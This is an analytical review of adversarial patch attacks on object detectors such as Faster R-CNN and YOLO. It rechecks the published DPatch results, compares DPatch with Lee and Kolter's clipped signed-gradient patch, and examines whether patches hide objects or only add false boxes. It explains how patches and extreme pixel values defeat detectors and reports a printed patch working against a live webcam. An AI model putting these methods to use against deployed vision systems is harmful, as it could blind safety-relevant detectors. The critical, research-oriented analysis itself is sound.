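Some patches achieved only part of their aim. Faster R-CNN classified the "bike" patch correctly but located it badly. With a "person" patch in a photograph of horses, YOLO missed the horses and reported only "person", with an odd box. Liu and colleagues attribute such boxes to a box loss that had not converged, and count both attacks as successes because the patches disable the detector. But Faster R-CNN still scores 25% with the "bike" patch, so "disable" is too strong a word for that attack.

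The untargeted patch caused another kind of error on YOLO. In a photograph of a bike, YOLO predicted a sofa and a person, and one of its predicted boxes shrank to a dot.

When discussing the position test, Liu and colleagues claim that the detector will misclassify all detected objects as the target class. Elsewhere they write that it ignores every region except the patch. A detector that ignores a horse returns no box for it, whereas one that relabels the horse as a person returns a "person" box around it. The mAP cannot distinguish these failures. Both leave the horse without a correct box, and a false "person" detection could come from either a relabelled horse or a "person" box on the patch. Liu and colleagues do not report how many objects were relabelled.

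For the "bike" patch, their per-class scores show that the claim is not literally true. With the patch fixed in the corner, Faster R-CNN still had an average precision (AP) of 41.09% for trains and 38.97% for cats. Under the eleven-point rule of Pascal VOC 2007, four recall levels can contribute at most 4/11, or 36.36%. Both scores are higher, so at least five levels contributed, and the fifth is a recall of 0.4. The detector therefore still found at least 40% of the trains and 40% of the cats, with correct labels and acceptable boxes.

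### Do the averages add up?

Liu and colleagues print all 20 class scores alongside the mAP for thirteen combinations of detector and patch. Nine of the thirteen printed means are correct to within rounding. The other four are not:

| Detector and patch | Printed mAP (%) | Mean of the printed class scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, no patch | 75.10 | 75.33 |
| Faster R-CNN, "tv" patch | 0.98 | 1.44 |
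| Faster R-CNN, "bike" patch in the corner | 25.14 | 25.41 |
| YOLO, untargeted patch | 0.00 | 3.40 |

The figure of 25.14 looks like 25.41 with two digits swapped. The text gives a different number, 24.72, for the same experiment. Two wrong entries would explain the gap in the "tv" row. If one of the three scores of 9.09 and one of the two scores of 0.16 were really 0, the mean would be exactly 0.98.

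The mean of 0.00 for YOLO under the untargeted patch cannot be right, because seven classes in that row score 9.10, and these alone bring the mean above 3. Liu and colleagues repeat the zero in the text and in the table on transfer between datasets. Lee and Kolter cite the result as 3.4, which agrees with the recalculated mean. With the mean corrected to 3.40, the untargeted patch lowers YOLO's score less than the targeted patch, which brings it to 1.85, whereas the printed figures show the opposite.

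Similarly, Liu and colleagues write in the text that the untargeted patch reduces Faster R-CNN's mAP to 0, but their table gives 2.90, and the class scores confirm that figure.

DPatch claims in its abstract that the patch brings the mAP of both detectors "below 1%". By the recalculated means, this is true for Faster R-CNN only with the "cow" patches, and for YOLO only with the patch trained on Faster R-CNN. Neither detector falls below 1% with an untargeted patch trained on that detector. The errors do not change the main result, because a fall from 65.7% to 3.4% is still a very large drop, but they make differences of a point or two between the patches unreliable.

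### What the class scores suggest about recall

Many of the class scores are simple fractions. Suppose that the detector's most confident "aeroplane" boxes are three false ones followed by a correct one, that precision never gets better than this 1/4, and that the detector finds fewer than a tenth of all aeroplanes. Only the recall level of 0 then contributes to the AP, which is 1/4 × 1/11, or 2.27%. Other values of the best precision give a short series:

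| Best precision, with recall below 10% | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 1/7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP (%) | 9.09 | 4.55 | 3.03 | 2.27 | 1.82 | 1.52 | 1.30 |

Nine of the 20 scores for the YOLO-trained patch on Faster R-CNN match a value in this series. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because all 20 scores are below 5%, and only six of the 500 possible two-decimal scores in that range belong to the series. Five scores in the row for the targeted patch on YOLO also match. The seven scores of 9.10 for the untargeted patch on YOLO are probably 9.09 rounded to one decimal.

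The scores in these classes suggest that the detector found fewer than a tenth of the real objects under their right names, which would mean the patch did more than add false boxes to an otherwise intact list. But other lists of detections give the same scores. For example, a precision of 1/4 at the two recall levels 0 and 0.1 also produces 4.55%, and in that case the detector found at least a tenth of the objects.

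AP can be low even when recall is perfect. Suppose the test set contains 250 cows and Faster R-CNN finds them all, but also reports the patch as a cow in each of the 4,952 test photographs, always with more confidence than any real cow. Precision is then highest at the end of the confidence-ranked list, where 250 of 5,202 "cow" boxes are correct, or 4.8%. The eleven-point rule assigns that precision to every recall level, so the AP is also 4.8%. With the 20-pixel "cow" patch, the actual AP for cows was 4.57%. That figure alone doesn't show whether the detector missed nearly all the cows or hardly any.

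This alternative is most plausible for the target class, where the patch itself supplies the false boxes. It is a poor explanation for birds, whose AP under the same patch was 0.00%, unless the patch also produced thousands of false bird detections across the photographs. Scores above 9.09% are easier to interpret because they require a recall of at least 10%. With the untargeted patch, Faster R-CNN scored above 9.09% for chairs (11.20%), cows (10.60%) and cars (9.80%). Liu and colleagues report only AP, not the recall for each class that would have settled the question.

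### Missing tests

Liu and colleagues never trained a patch on only the class loss or only the box loss, so they have no direct evidence for their central idea that a patch must attack both. The indirect evidence is mixed. On Faster R-CNN, the box loss converged well for the "tv" patch and badly for the "bike" patch, and the "tv" patch was far stronger. But the box loss also converged badly for "person", and the "person" patch trained on YOLO still brought Faster R-CNN down to 1.72%.

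The DPatch paper also reports no control with a patch of random pixels. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), untrained random patches generally lowered the scores of detectors for overhead images, and trained patches lowered them further. Part of that loss came from covering a significant fraction of the image. A DPatch covers much less, about 0.9% of a 500 by 375 photograph when the patch is 40 pixels wide and 3.4% when it is 80, so ordinary random pixels in a corner would probably do little. A more useful control would be a random patch with the same range of pixel values as the trained one. If it did comparable damage, the cause would be the extreme values and not the trained pattern.

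All the attacks were digital: Liu and colleagues did not print a patch and photograph it.

The guide to Liu and colleagues' released code gives test commands for both kinds of attack and a trained patch to download, but only for YOLO. Anyone checking the Faster R-CNN scores has to rebuild that experiment.

The most serious problem is that DPatch does not clip the patch's pixel values to the valid range, which Lee and Kolter call a substantial flaw. If values did leave that range, the scores are for a patch fed to the network as raw numbers, and saving it as an ordinary image file would change it.

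## Does DPatch still work when its pixels must be valid?

Lee and Kolter trained DPatch with and without clipping its pixels to the valid range, and compared it with their own attack. All their experiments used YOLOv3, a one-stage detector, so they have no results for detectors with a proposal stage. They state that the original DPatch patches were never clipped, but not whether they learned this from the paper, the code or a finished patch.

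### Two ways to update a patch

Let $y_{\text{patch}}$ be the replacement ground truth, which contains only the patch's box and a label, and let $y_{\text{true}}$ be the real boxes and classes. $A(x, t, P)$ is image $x$ with patch $P$ pasted in after a transformation $t$. DPatch descends towards the replacement:

$$P \leftarrow P - \eta\, \nabla_P L(A(x,t,P);\, y_{\text{patch}}).$$

Lee and Kolter climb away from the truth:

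$$P \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(P + \eta\, \text{sign}(\nabla_P L(A(x,t,P);\, y_{\text{true}}))\big).$$

Here 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. The sign function turns each part of the gradient into +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full step $\eta$, however small its gradient. The clip keeps every value between 0 and 1.

Lee and Kolter's rule needs no target label and resembles equation (2) of *DPATCH*, the untargeted objective that Liu and colleagues state but do not use in the training procedure they describe.

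### What clipping did to the scores

The YOLOv3 model came pretrained on COCO and took images of 416 by 416 pixels. Each patch trained for 300,000 iterations. In the unclipped test it stayed in the top left corner at 120 by 120 pixels. These are the mAP scores, in percent, at three confidence thresholds below which the detector throws a box away:

| Patch | Threshold 0.001 | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 |
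|---|---|---|---|
| none | 55.4 | 50.3 | 40.9 |
| DPatch, unclipped | 9.21 | 7.23 | 4.88 |
| DPatch, clipped | 39.6 | 34.7 | 26.8 |
| Lee and Kolter's, unclipped | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Lee and Kolter's, clipped | 13.8 | 10.4 | 7.2 |

At the lowest threshold, YOLOv3 kept 17% of its clean score under the unclipped DPatch and 71% under the clipped one. Its AP for trains was still 69% with the clipped DPatch in the image.

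The two tests differed in more than clipping. In the clipped test, the patch could appear anywhere in the image, its side varied from 80 to 120 pixels, it tilted by up to 5 or 10 degrees depending on the axis, and its brightness varied by a factor of 0.4 to 1.6. These changes make the attack harder. Lee and Kolter's own patch became less effective under the same changes, with mAP rising from 0.25% to 13.8%. They report no test of a clipped patch of fixed size in the corner, which would have shown the effect of clipping alone. Both clipped patches faced the same conditions, so the gap between DPatch's 39.6% and their patch's 13.8% must come from the update rules.

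The clipped DPatch may be even weaker than its score indicates, because it is large enough to hide some objects whatever its pattern. At 80 to 120 pixels wide, it covers 4% to 8% of a 416-pixel image, whereas the default DPatch covers about 0.9% of a typical Pascal VOC photograph. Lee and Kolter write that the clipped DPatch is only marginally better than a random image, though they give no score for the random image. Extra restarts and tuning did not improve the clipped DPatch much.

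Their own result is also a little weaker than they make it sound. They conclude that their attack lowers YOLOv3's score from 55.4% to single digits, but those figures come from different thresholds. At a threshold of 0.001, where the clean score is 55.4%, the clipped patch lowers it only to 13.8%. The single-digit score in the table, 7.2%, was measured at a threshold of 0.5, where the clean score is 40.9%.

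### Why extreme pixel values are so powerful

A convolution is a weighted sum of its inputs. For a unit whose receptive field contains part of the patch and part of a dog, the sum is

$$z = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{patch}} w_i\, p_i \;+ \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{dog}} w_j\, x_j \;+\; b.$$

If every pixel $p_i$ lies between 0 and 1, the weights limit how far the patch can move $z$. Without that restriction there is no limit, because making the patch's pixels 50 times as large makes its contribution to the sum 50 times as large, while the dog's contribution stays the same.

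The later layers do little to undo this. The usual activation function, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so an input 50 times as large gives an output 50 times as large. The leaky variant in YOLOv3 and max pooling scale in the same way. Batch normalisation rescales values inside the network, but at test time it normally uses averages stored during training, so it does not adapt to an unusual image. With large enough pixel values, almost any unit that the patch can reach will respond mainly to the patch.

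Suppose a detector gives the dog a confidence of 0.95, which corresponds to a raw score of 2.94 before the final squashing function. A distant patch with valid pixels might lower the raw score by 0.5, leaving a confidence of 0.92. If the effect grows in proportion to the pixel values, values 12 times as large lower the raw score by 6, and the confidence falls below 0.05. Extreme values therefore help most where a valid patch has only a faint influence, as it does on distant objects. They do not widen the receptive field, though, so any convolutional output that the patch could not reach before stays the same.

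Nobody has published how far the pixels of an unclipped DPatch drift. Lee and Kolter ran their update rule for 300,000 iterations with a starting step size of 0.1, which is large enough for a pixel to cross the whole valid range in ten iterations.

The range of pixel values matters even within valid limits. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) rendered patches onto traffic signs in real street photographs and matched each patch to the light on its sign by multiplying its pixel values by one number and adding another. On a shaded sign, white might become mid-grey. Without this step, the patch kept its full contrast, and the mAP of Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, was 15 points lower under attack. Part of that difference could come from the change in colour rather than in contrast, but the result fits the argument about large values.

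### Does the patch's own cell explain the failure?

Lee and Kolter blame the replacement ground truth, in which the only box sits on the patch. A single grid cell of YOLOv3 is responsible for that box, and they suspect that this cell dominates the loss. Once the detector recognises the patch, also reporting the dog and the sofa adds little to the loss. In their own attack, every cell that holds a real object contributes to the loss.

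Whether this explanation works depends on how the program adds up the loss. YOLOv3 predicts 10,647 boxes for an image of this size. Suppose that 15 of them sit on real objects with a confidence of 0.95, and that the box on the patch starts with a confidence of 0.01. Under the log loss, each of the 15 boxes adds $-\ln 0.05$, or 3.0, for a total of 45, and the patch's box adds $-\ln 0.01$, or 4.6. If the program simply sums these terms, the real objects outweigh the patch by ten to one and the explanation fails. If it averages the boxes labelled "object" and those labelled "no object" separately, the real objects contribute 45/10,646, or 0.004, against 4.6 for the patch, and the explanation works well. Lee and Kolter do not give the weights in their loss.

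Even in the second case, a very small gradient against the real objects remains once the detector detects the patch. DPatch moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so training nearly stops at that point, whereas signed steps would continue at full size. Lee and Kolter changed the target and switched to signed steps at the same time, and either change could matter. A run with the DPatch target and signed steps would separate the two effects. Lee and Kolter's failed attempts at tuning are some evidence that step size is not the whole problem.

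Their observations partly support the explanation. YOLOv3 often detected the clipped DPatch with high confidence and still detected everything else, as expected if recognising the patch was enough to satisfy the loss. But without clipping, the same loss reduced mAP to 9.21%. Either the loss does suppress detections of real objects when pixel values are unrestricted, or the extreme pixel values disrupt those detections as a side effect. The loss on the real objects' boxes during training would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

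They also plotted the confidence of YOLOv3's boxes before non-maximum suppression for a random image. With their own clipped patch, most of the confident boxes clustered on the patch, although their loss doesn't reward placing a box there. A cluster of boxes on a patch therefore doesn't prove that the replacement ground truth caused it, since their attack produced the same cluster without one.

The cell argument doesn't apply directly to Faster R-CNN, which has no responsible cell. But in Faster R-CNN too, only a few of the anchors sampled in each training step lie on a real object.

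### The webcam demonstration

Lee and Kolter printed their own patch, not a DPatch, on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam in natural light while YOLOv3 ran live. The patch made the detector miss objects that the patch did not overlap, including moving ones, as long as the patch stayed steady.

The effect weakened with distance. With the patch at the side of the picture, they had to enlarge it to suppress objects farther away, and it failed against objects that YOLOv3 detected with enough confidence. This is hard to reconcile with their abstract's claim that a patch placed anywhere can make the detector miss every object. They don't report how many frames they tested or how many objects were missed, so the demonstration shows that a printed patch can work at a distance but not how often it does.

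The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) repeats both the clipping flaw and the limit with distance. It cites Lee and Kolter for the flaw and adds no test of its own.

### Attacks on Faster R-CNN with valid pixels

Several later papers report results for "DPatch" on Faster R-CNN, but the name now refers to different attacks. For example, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used software library, includes Lee and Kolter's attack under the name "Robust DPatch", although that attack drops the replacement ground truth that defines the original DPatch.

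*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* used this version, with clipping, against several Faster R-CNN models. It raised the loss on the boxes that the detector reports for the clean image, so it needed no human labels. Each patch normally trained for 150,000 iterations. Two of the models had useful scores to begin with, one for cars in aerial photographs and one for a military vehicle filmed from a drone. Their mAP, in percent, averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95:

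| Patch | Aerial photographs | Drone video |
|---|---|---|
| none | 45 | 71 |
| random pixels, 160 × 160 | 40 | 71 |
| trained, 160 × 160 | 19 | 14 |
| random pixels, 320 × 320 | 27 | 71 |
| trained, 320 × 320 | 0 | 2 |

The drone result is more informative because the smaller patch covers only about 1.2% of a 1920 by 1080 frame, and random pixels of either size left the score unchanged. A patch with valid pixels can therefore lower the mAP of a Faster R-CNN in digital images, at least with Lee and Kolter's rule. Recall on the drone frames hardly changed, which suggests that the patch lowered mAP more by adding false boxes than by hiding objects.

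*Segment and Complete*, by a different Liu et al. from the DPatch team, gives further results for signed gradient ascent on the loss for the true labels, with pixels kept between 0 and 1. On COCO, patches 75, 100 and 125 pixels wide reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 49.0% to 19.8%, 14.4% and 9.9%. The attack was easier here because each patch had to work on only one image and in one place.

*Segment and Complete* also re-trained DPatch itself, with 200 iterations per image, on Faster R-CNN and on SSD, another one-stage detector. On SSD, DPatch reduced mAP from 44.5% to 21.5%, 16.9% and 12.5% for the same three sizes. An attack that takes signed steps with momentum reduced it to 17.6%, 10.4% and 6.0%. DPatch was again weaker, but by 4 to 7 points, compared with 26 points in Lee and Kolter's clipped test. An inefficient training rule probably matters less when a patch is made for one image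 than when it must work on all images. The paper does not specify which loss its DPatch used, so this version may not be the original method.

In *REAP*, Hingun and colleagues re-implemented DPatch, modifying it to attack the detector's ordinary training loss, clipping the pixels, and putting the patch on the traffic sign it was meant to hide. They made one patch for each class of sign from five photographs. On Faster R-CNN, a patch representing 10 by 10 inches raised the share of missed or misclassified signs from 4.3% to 15.4% and lowered mAP from 72.9% to 59.4%. Two patches of 10 by 20 inches raised the share to 50.0%. In a simpler version of the benchmark with 11 classes of sign, the small patch succeeded on 39.2% of the signs that Faster R-CNN had detected. The rate was 73.1% on drawings of signs pasted onto random backgrounds, a common test in earlier work. These results are for patches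 that cover part of their target, whereas the original DPatch was supposed to work from a corner.

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, re-trained both toolbox attacks, but on different detectors: DPatch on YOLOv3 and Robust DPatch on Faster R-CNN. Lee and Kolter had tested their attack only on YOLOv3, so this pairing moves it to a two-stage detector. Biton and colleagues measured the detector's confidence in five objects, including a car, a cup and a potted plant:

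| Attack and detector | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch on YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Robust DPatch on Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Even with the digital patch, Faster R-CNN's confidence in each of the five objects stayed at 0.59 or higher, so at a threshold of 0.5 it would still have detected all five. Biton and colleagues trained their patches for at most 1,000 iterations, compared with 200,000 in the original, so longer training might make them more effective. They never ran the two attacks on the same detector, so the table doesn't show which attack is stronger.

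### Baselines copied from the original paper

Other authors compare their attacks with DPatch without running it. In *RPAttack*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) hide objects by changing a few scattered pixels, chosen separately for each image. They compare this attack with DPatch class by class, on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone. Huang, Wang and colleagues almost certainly copied the DPatch scores from Liu and colleagues, because all 20 match the published results for the "tv" patch to the second decimal. The two papers also used different detectors, since Faster R-CNN without a patch scored 81.7% in *RPAttack* and 75.10% in *DPATCH*.

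Huang and colleagues also criticise DPatch as large and slow to train. The criticism of its size is wrong for the patch in their table. That patch measures 20 by 20 pixels, about 0.2% of a typical Pascal VOC photograph, while their own attack changes 0.32% of the pixels on average. Training a DPatch takes 200,000 iterations, but the same patch is then used on every image. *RPAttack* allows up to 2,000 iterations for each image, so attacking all 4,952 test photographs could take nearly 10 million.

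The habit has lasted into 2026. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) introduce PatchBandit, which needs only a detector's output scores and searches for a patch's position, pattern and size for each image. They state that their comparison table quotes published results for earlier attacks. For DPatch they quote the fall from 65.70% to 0.00%, which is the YOLO result, although they also test their own attack on Faster R-CNN. The 0.00% is also the misprinted mean, which should be 3.40%.

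PatchBandit keeps its pixels valid and, according to MohajerAnsari and colleagues, succeeds on 89.7% of images with Faster R-CNN. Success means the confidence in the image's top class falls by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less. Their table gives a confidence drop of only 0.075 for the same experiment, too small to fit that definition, so they may have calculated the two figures differently. Neither figure can be compared with an mAP from *DPATCH*, where a single patch had to work on every photograph.

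## Are real objects lost, or does only the score fall?

The example of the 250 cows showed that a patch can lower AP sharply without hiding any objects, because the scoring program counts confident boxes on the patch as false detections.

### How false boxes alone can collapse the score

Suppose four test photographs show one person each, and an attacker pastes a patch into all of them. The detector finds all four people with a confidence of 0.90, but it also reports every patch as a "person" with a confidence of 0.99. Sorted by confidence, its "person" boxes are:

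| Rank | Box | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | the four patches | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | first person | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 6 | second person | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 7 | third person | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 8 | fourth person | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Precision is highest at the end of the list, so the eleven-point rule assigns 0.50 to every recall level and the AP is 50%. Without the patches it would be 100%. A detector that missed two of the four people and reported no false boxes would score 6/11, or 54.5%, so one false box per photograph lowers the AP slightly more than missing half of the people does.

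In general, if a detector finds all $N$ objects of a class but ranks $F$ false boxes above them,

$$\text{AP} = \frac{N}{N + F}.$$

With nine false boxes on each patch, the AP in the example drops to 4/40, or 10%, even though the detector still finds everyone. NMS keeps all nine if they overlap little enough. The order of the boxes matters more than their number, because false boxes with a confidence of 0.80 would rank below the boxes around the people and leave the AP at 100%, however many there were.

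False boxes with a single label, such as "person", lower the AP of only that class. Pascal VOC has 20 classes, so reducing one class's AP to zero lowers mAP by at most 5 points. False "tv" boxes alone cannot explain why the "tv" patch of Liu and colleagues lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.10% to 0.98%. Either the detector lost real objects in the other 19 classes, or the patch also produced confident false boxes in nearly all of them. An untargeted patch trained on the true labels can more easily produce false boxes in many classes, because nothing in its training ties them to one class.

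### YOLOv2 still finds the people

Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors*, scored each attack twice to separate the two effects, once with all boxes and once without the false positives on the patch. They used YOLOv2, a one-stage detector, and measured the AP for "person" on Pascal VOC photographs rescaled to 416 by 416 pixels. The patches were 100 pixels wide, about 5.8% of the image, and sat in the top left corner. They clipped the pixels to the valid range and trained every patch for 100,000 iterations. They used only photographs in which the patch covered no object of interest, so that hiding an object could not lower the score.

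They then tested the finished patches on a YOLO network with other weights, and in the opposite corner of the image. "Corrected" means without the false positives on the patch, and all scores are in percent:

| Test | No patch | DPatch | DPatch, corrected | Lee and Kolter | Lee and Kolter, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| training conditions | 76.13 | 71.42 | 75.01 | 10.56 | 74.36 |
| other network weights | 76.13 | 73.34 | 75.25 | 60.35 | 75.42 |
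| opposite corner | 80.01 | 70.61 | 77.87 | 53.02 | 78.73 |

Under the training conditions, Lee and Kolter's patch lowered YOLOv2's score by nearly 66 points, and the correction restored almost 64 of them. The detector still found nearly all the people it had found before. If the formula for a perfect detector roughly holds here, a drop to a seventh of the original score means about six confident false "person" boxes for every real person. DPatch lowered the score by less than 5 points, and the correction restored 3.6 of them.

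The test can detect real losses. A patch by Saha and colleagues, which lowers the probability of one chosen class, left AP at 59.47% even after the correction.

The result for Lee and Kolter's attack fits its training objective. They trained the patch to increase the detector's loss on the true labels, and both false boxes and missed people increase that loss. The grid cells on the patch are the easiest to influence because the patch fills most of their input area. Training therefore probably increased the loss by producing false boxes there.

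Labarbarie and colleagues also plotted YOLOv2's objectness in each grid cell, averaged over the test photographs. With DPatch and with Lee and Kolter's patch, objectness was concentrated on the patch. Liu and colleagues had seen a similar concentration of YOLO's boxes and concluded that the patch occupied all the regions of interest. But YOLOv2's corrected score was almost unchanged despite this concentration, so high objectness on the patch does not reduce objectness for a person elsewhere in the picture.

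Even the effect of the false boxes depended on the training conditions. Under those conditions, false boxes from Lee and Kolter's patch lowered the score by 64 points, compared with 15 on a network with other weights. They lowered it by 26 when the patch was in the opposite corner, perhaps because the patch had adapted to the image edges near its original position. DPatch's false boxes lowered the score more after the move, by 7 points instead of 3.6, which Labarbarie and colleagues do not explain. The photographs also differed between the two corners, because the corner used for the patch had to be free of objects. The paper gives a single clean score for the two networks, so differences of about a point in the middle row mean little.

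The test covers only one class on one detector, so it is limited evidence. Labarbarie and colleagues do not name the target class of their DPatch. If it was not "person", most false boxes on the patch would carry another label and not affect the "person" score, and the test would understate the effect of false boxes. The result also does not prove that the 13.8% Lee and Kolter measured on YOLOv3 came from false boxes. They averaged over the 80 classes of COCO, where the collapse of one class lowers the average by at most 1.25 points, so false boxes would have had to lower the scores of dozens of classes. Lee and Kolter also saw YOLOv3 miss real objects in front of the webcam.

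### Faster R-CNN in simulated scenes

The most detailed counts for a two-stage detector come from Armory, a software testbed for attacks and defences developed at the company Two Six. Its single-camera tests use Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, according to Armory's *Scenarios*. In the source code, the detector also has a feature pyramid, which lets the RPN search feature maps at several scales.

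The images come from CARLA, a driving simulator. The software replaces a green screen in each image with the patch, adjusted to the scene's lighting as if someone had printed it. The green screens differ in size and shape, so each image presumably gets its own patch, which is easier for an attacker than training one patch for all images. The attack is a custom version of "Robust DPatch", the toolbox attack modelled on Lee and Kolter's.

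Besides mAP, Armory reports four counts. Armory Library's *metrics package*, the documentation of a related package, defines them with a confidence threshold and an IoU threshold of 0.5:

- The true-positive rate is the share of real objects that the detector finds with the correct label.
- The misclassification rate is the share that it finds with a wrong label.
- The disappearance rate is the remaining share, the missed objects.
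- Hallucinations are boxes, counted per image, that match no real object.

An early test used ten street images for each of three patch sizes. *Scenarios* gives these results without and with the patch, and the sizes come from Armory's *Adversarial Datasets*:

| Patch area, share of image | mAP (%) | Found with correct label (%) | Missed (%) | False boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5% | 43 → 19 | 57 → 54 | 37 → 40 | 0.8 → 7.6 |
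| 0.5% to 0.75% | 48 → 24 | 60 → 61 | 39 → 39 | 1.2 → 12.4 |
| 0.75% to 1% | 38 → 17 | 59 → 57 | 36 → 37 | 1.0 → 10.3 |

In all three rows mAP fell by half or more, but Faster R-CNN found about as many real objects as it did without the patch, and slightly more with the medium patch. The extra errors were false boxes, which were about ten times as numerous as without the patch. A reader who saw only the mAP column would wrongly conclude that a patch covering less than 1% of the image had hidden half of the traffic.

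Later tests added a second attack, "Adversarial Patch". The street results below are from Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, and the rest are from a later release of Armory. The later ones appear to show scenes from above and not street scenes, since one of the attacks in the same table has configuration files only for overhead images. Each cell gives the value with no patch, with Robust DPatch and with Adversarial Patch, in that order:

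| Test images | mAP (%) | Found with correct label (%) | False boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| street, 31 | 76 / 68 / 54 | 75 / 67 / 62 | 4.0 / 4.5 / 22.2 |
| street, 20 | 79 / 72 / 38 | 82 / 65 / 57 | 4.1 / 4.8 / 42.6 |
| overhead, 20 | 78 / 69 / 1 | 81 / 72 / 5 | 6.2 / 7.9 / 91.5 |
| overhead, 25, "hallucination" | 74 / 32 / 0 | 80 / 78 / 0 | 3.6 / 30.3 / 100.0 |
| overhead, 25, "disappearance" | 74 / 63 / 1 | 72 / 64 / 2 | 5.4 / 8.1 / 99.2 |

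In the "hallucination" row, as in the early test, mAP fell much more than the share of objects found. Robust DPatch cut mAP from 74% to 32%, but the share of objects found fell only from 80% to 78%. The split's name suggests that its makers chose the images for attacks that add false boxes, so the difference between the two drops may not be typical.

The second row shows that mAP can understate the loss of real objects as well as exaggerate it. Robust DPatch lowered mAP by only 7 points on the 20 street images, but the share of missed objects doubled from 16% to 32%. The confidence threshold probably explains this. If a patch lowers the confidence of a real car from 0.6 to 0.4, the car counts as missed at a threshold of 0.5. The mAP calculation still includes the car's box, so mAP barely falls as long as few false boxes rank above that box. A system that acts only on boxes above 0.5 would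 ignore the car.

The patch probably did not cause these losses by covering objects. Every image contains a green screen from the start, so the patch should hide nothing that was visible before. The detector also relabeled few objects. The misclassification rate stayed at or below 8% for every undefended patch in these single-camera tests and hardly rose in any of them. Liu and colleagues had claimed that the original DPatch makes the detector misclassify all detected objects as the target class, but this different attack did not have that effect.

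The samples are very small. If Armory averages the rates over images, as Armory Library's per-image counts suggest, each image in a set of 25 accounts for up to 4 percentage points. The drop from 80% to 78% is then equivalent to losing half the objects in one image, and the drop from 81% to 72% on 20 images is equivalent to losing all the objects in about two. Armory reports one run per setting. An earlier release tested the same two attacks on 20 overhead images from another version of the data. In that test, Robust DPatch with the same step size and number of iterations lowered mAP from 65% to 43%, more than twice the loss in the table.

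### False boxes can push real ones off the list

On the 20 overhead images, Adversarial Patch lowered mAP to 1% and the detector missed 95% of the objects, which looks far more destructive than Robust DPatch. Many of those misses may also be due to false boxes displacing correct ones. Armory uses the Faster R-CNN from the torchvision library, which by default returns only the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image. In the "hallucination" split, the average number of false boxes was exactly 100.0, which would be unlikely without such a limit.

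If the output is limited to 100 boxes and 100 false boxes score higher than a real car, the car's box is dropped and the test counts the car as missed, even if the detector found it with a confidence of 0.9. A patch can also make the detector miss a car by greatly lowering the car's own confidence. The user loses the car in both cases, but raising the limit to 1,000 boxes would bring it back only if false boxes had displaced it. Armory reports no test with a higher limit, so the 95% could contain any mixture of the two cases.

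The limit should matter less for Adversarial Patch on the street images, where false boxes averaged 22 and 43 per image, although some images may still have reached it. The limit cannot explain the 17-point drop that Robust DPatch caused on the 20 street images, because the detector averaged fewer than five false boxes per image there.

Results for a targeted version of Adversarial Patch again show that the number of false boxes predicts mAP poorly. In the "hallucination" split, this patch produced 71 false boxes per image and left mAP at 60%, whereas Robust DPatch produced 30 and left mAP at 32%. If the targeted patch put nearly all its false boxes into one class, the AP of the other classes would have stayed intact.

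### A weak attack is not a strong detector

The mild results for Robust DPatch may partly reflect the limits of the attack, since the same detector kept 69% mAP under Robust DPatch but only 1% under Adversarial Patch in the same place. According to a later version of Armory's *Scenarios*, Adversarial Patch uses a differentiable transformation to fit the patch into the scene, while Robust DPatch uses a non-differentiable one. The attacker can trace the loss back through the warping and lighting to each pixel of the patch if the transformation is differentiable, but otherwise has to approximate that step.

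The attacks were also optimised differently. On the overhead images, Robust DPatch ran for 2,000 iterations with a step size of 0.002. Adversarial Patch ran for 500 iterations with a step size of 0.05 and used the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step for each pixel. Because the attacks differed in several ways, the comparison does not show which difference made one stronger.

Robust DPatch was also the weaker attack in Armory's other tests on Faster R-CNN. On 100 satellite images from the xView collection, patches 50, 75 and 100 pixels wide lowered mAP from 28.4% to 19.3%, 18.4% and 17.3%. Masked PGD, which takes repeated gradient steps confined to the patch, lowered it to 14.2%, 7.1% and 7.6% at the same sizes. The xView sample is larger, but Armory gives only mAP for it, so the cause of the fall is unknown. Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* covers a video tracker that uses Faster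 R-CNN to find pedestrians. On 20 videos, Robust DPatch lowered the tracker's detection accuracy from 49% to 39%, and Adversarial Patch lowered it to 18%.

Another test measures only whether the detector reports the patch as a chosen object, which is one half of what a targeted DPatch should do. On green-screen images from the D-APRICOT dataset, Robust DPatch succeeded in 56% of 100 trials against Faster R-CNN, and masked PGD in 99%. The images have no annotations for other objects, so this test cannot measure whether the detector also lost any.

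### What the toolbox calls DPatch

None of Armory's results is for the original DPatch. The attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or build on it, and its versions depart from the method of Liu and colleagues. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* documentation describes two classes, `DPatch` and `RobustDPatch`:

| | Original DPatch | Toolbox `DPatch` | Toolbox `RobustDPatch` |
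|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for an untargeted patch | the patch's box with label 0 | the true boxes and labels | boxes and labels that the user supplies |
| Position in training | top left corner, or random | random | fixed, by default the top left corner |
| Other transformations | none | none | crops, quarter turns and brightness, all off by default |
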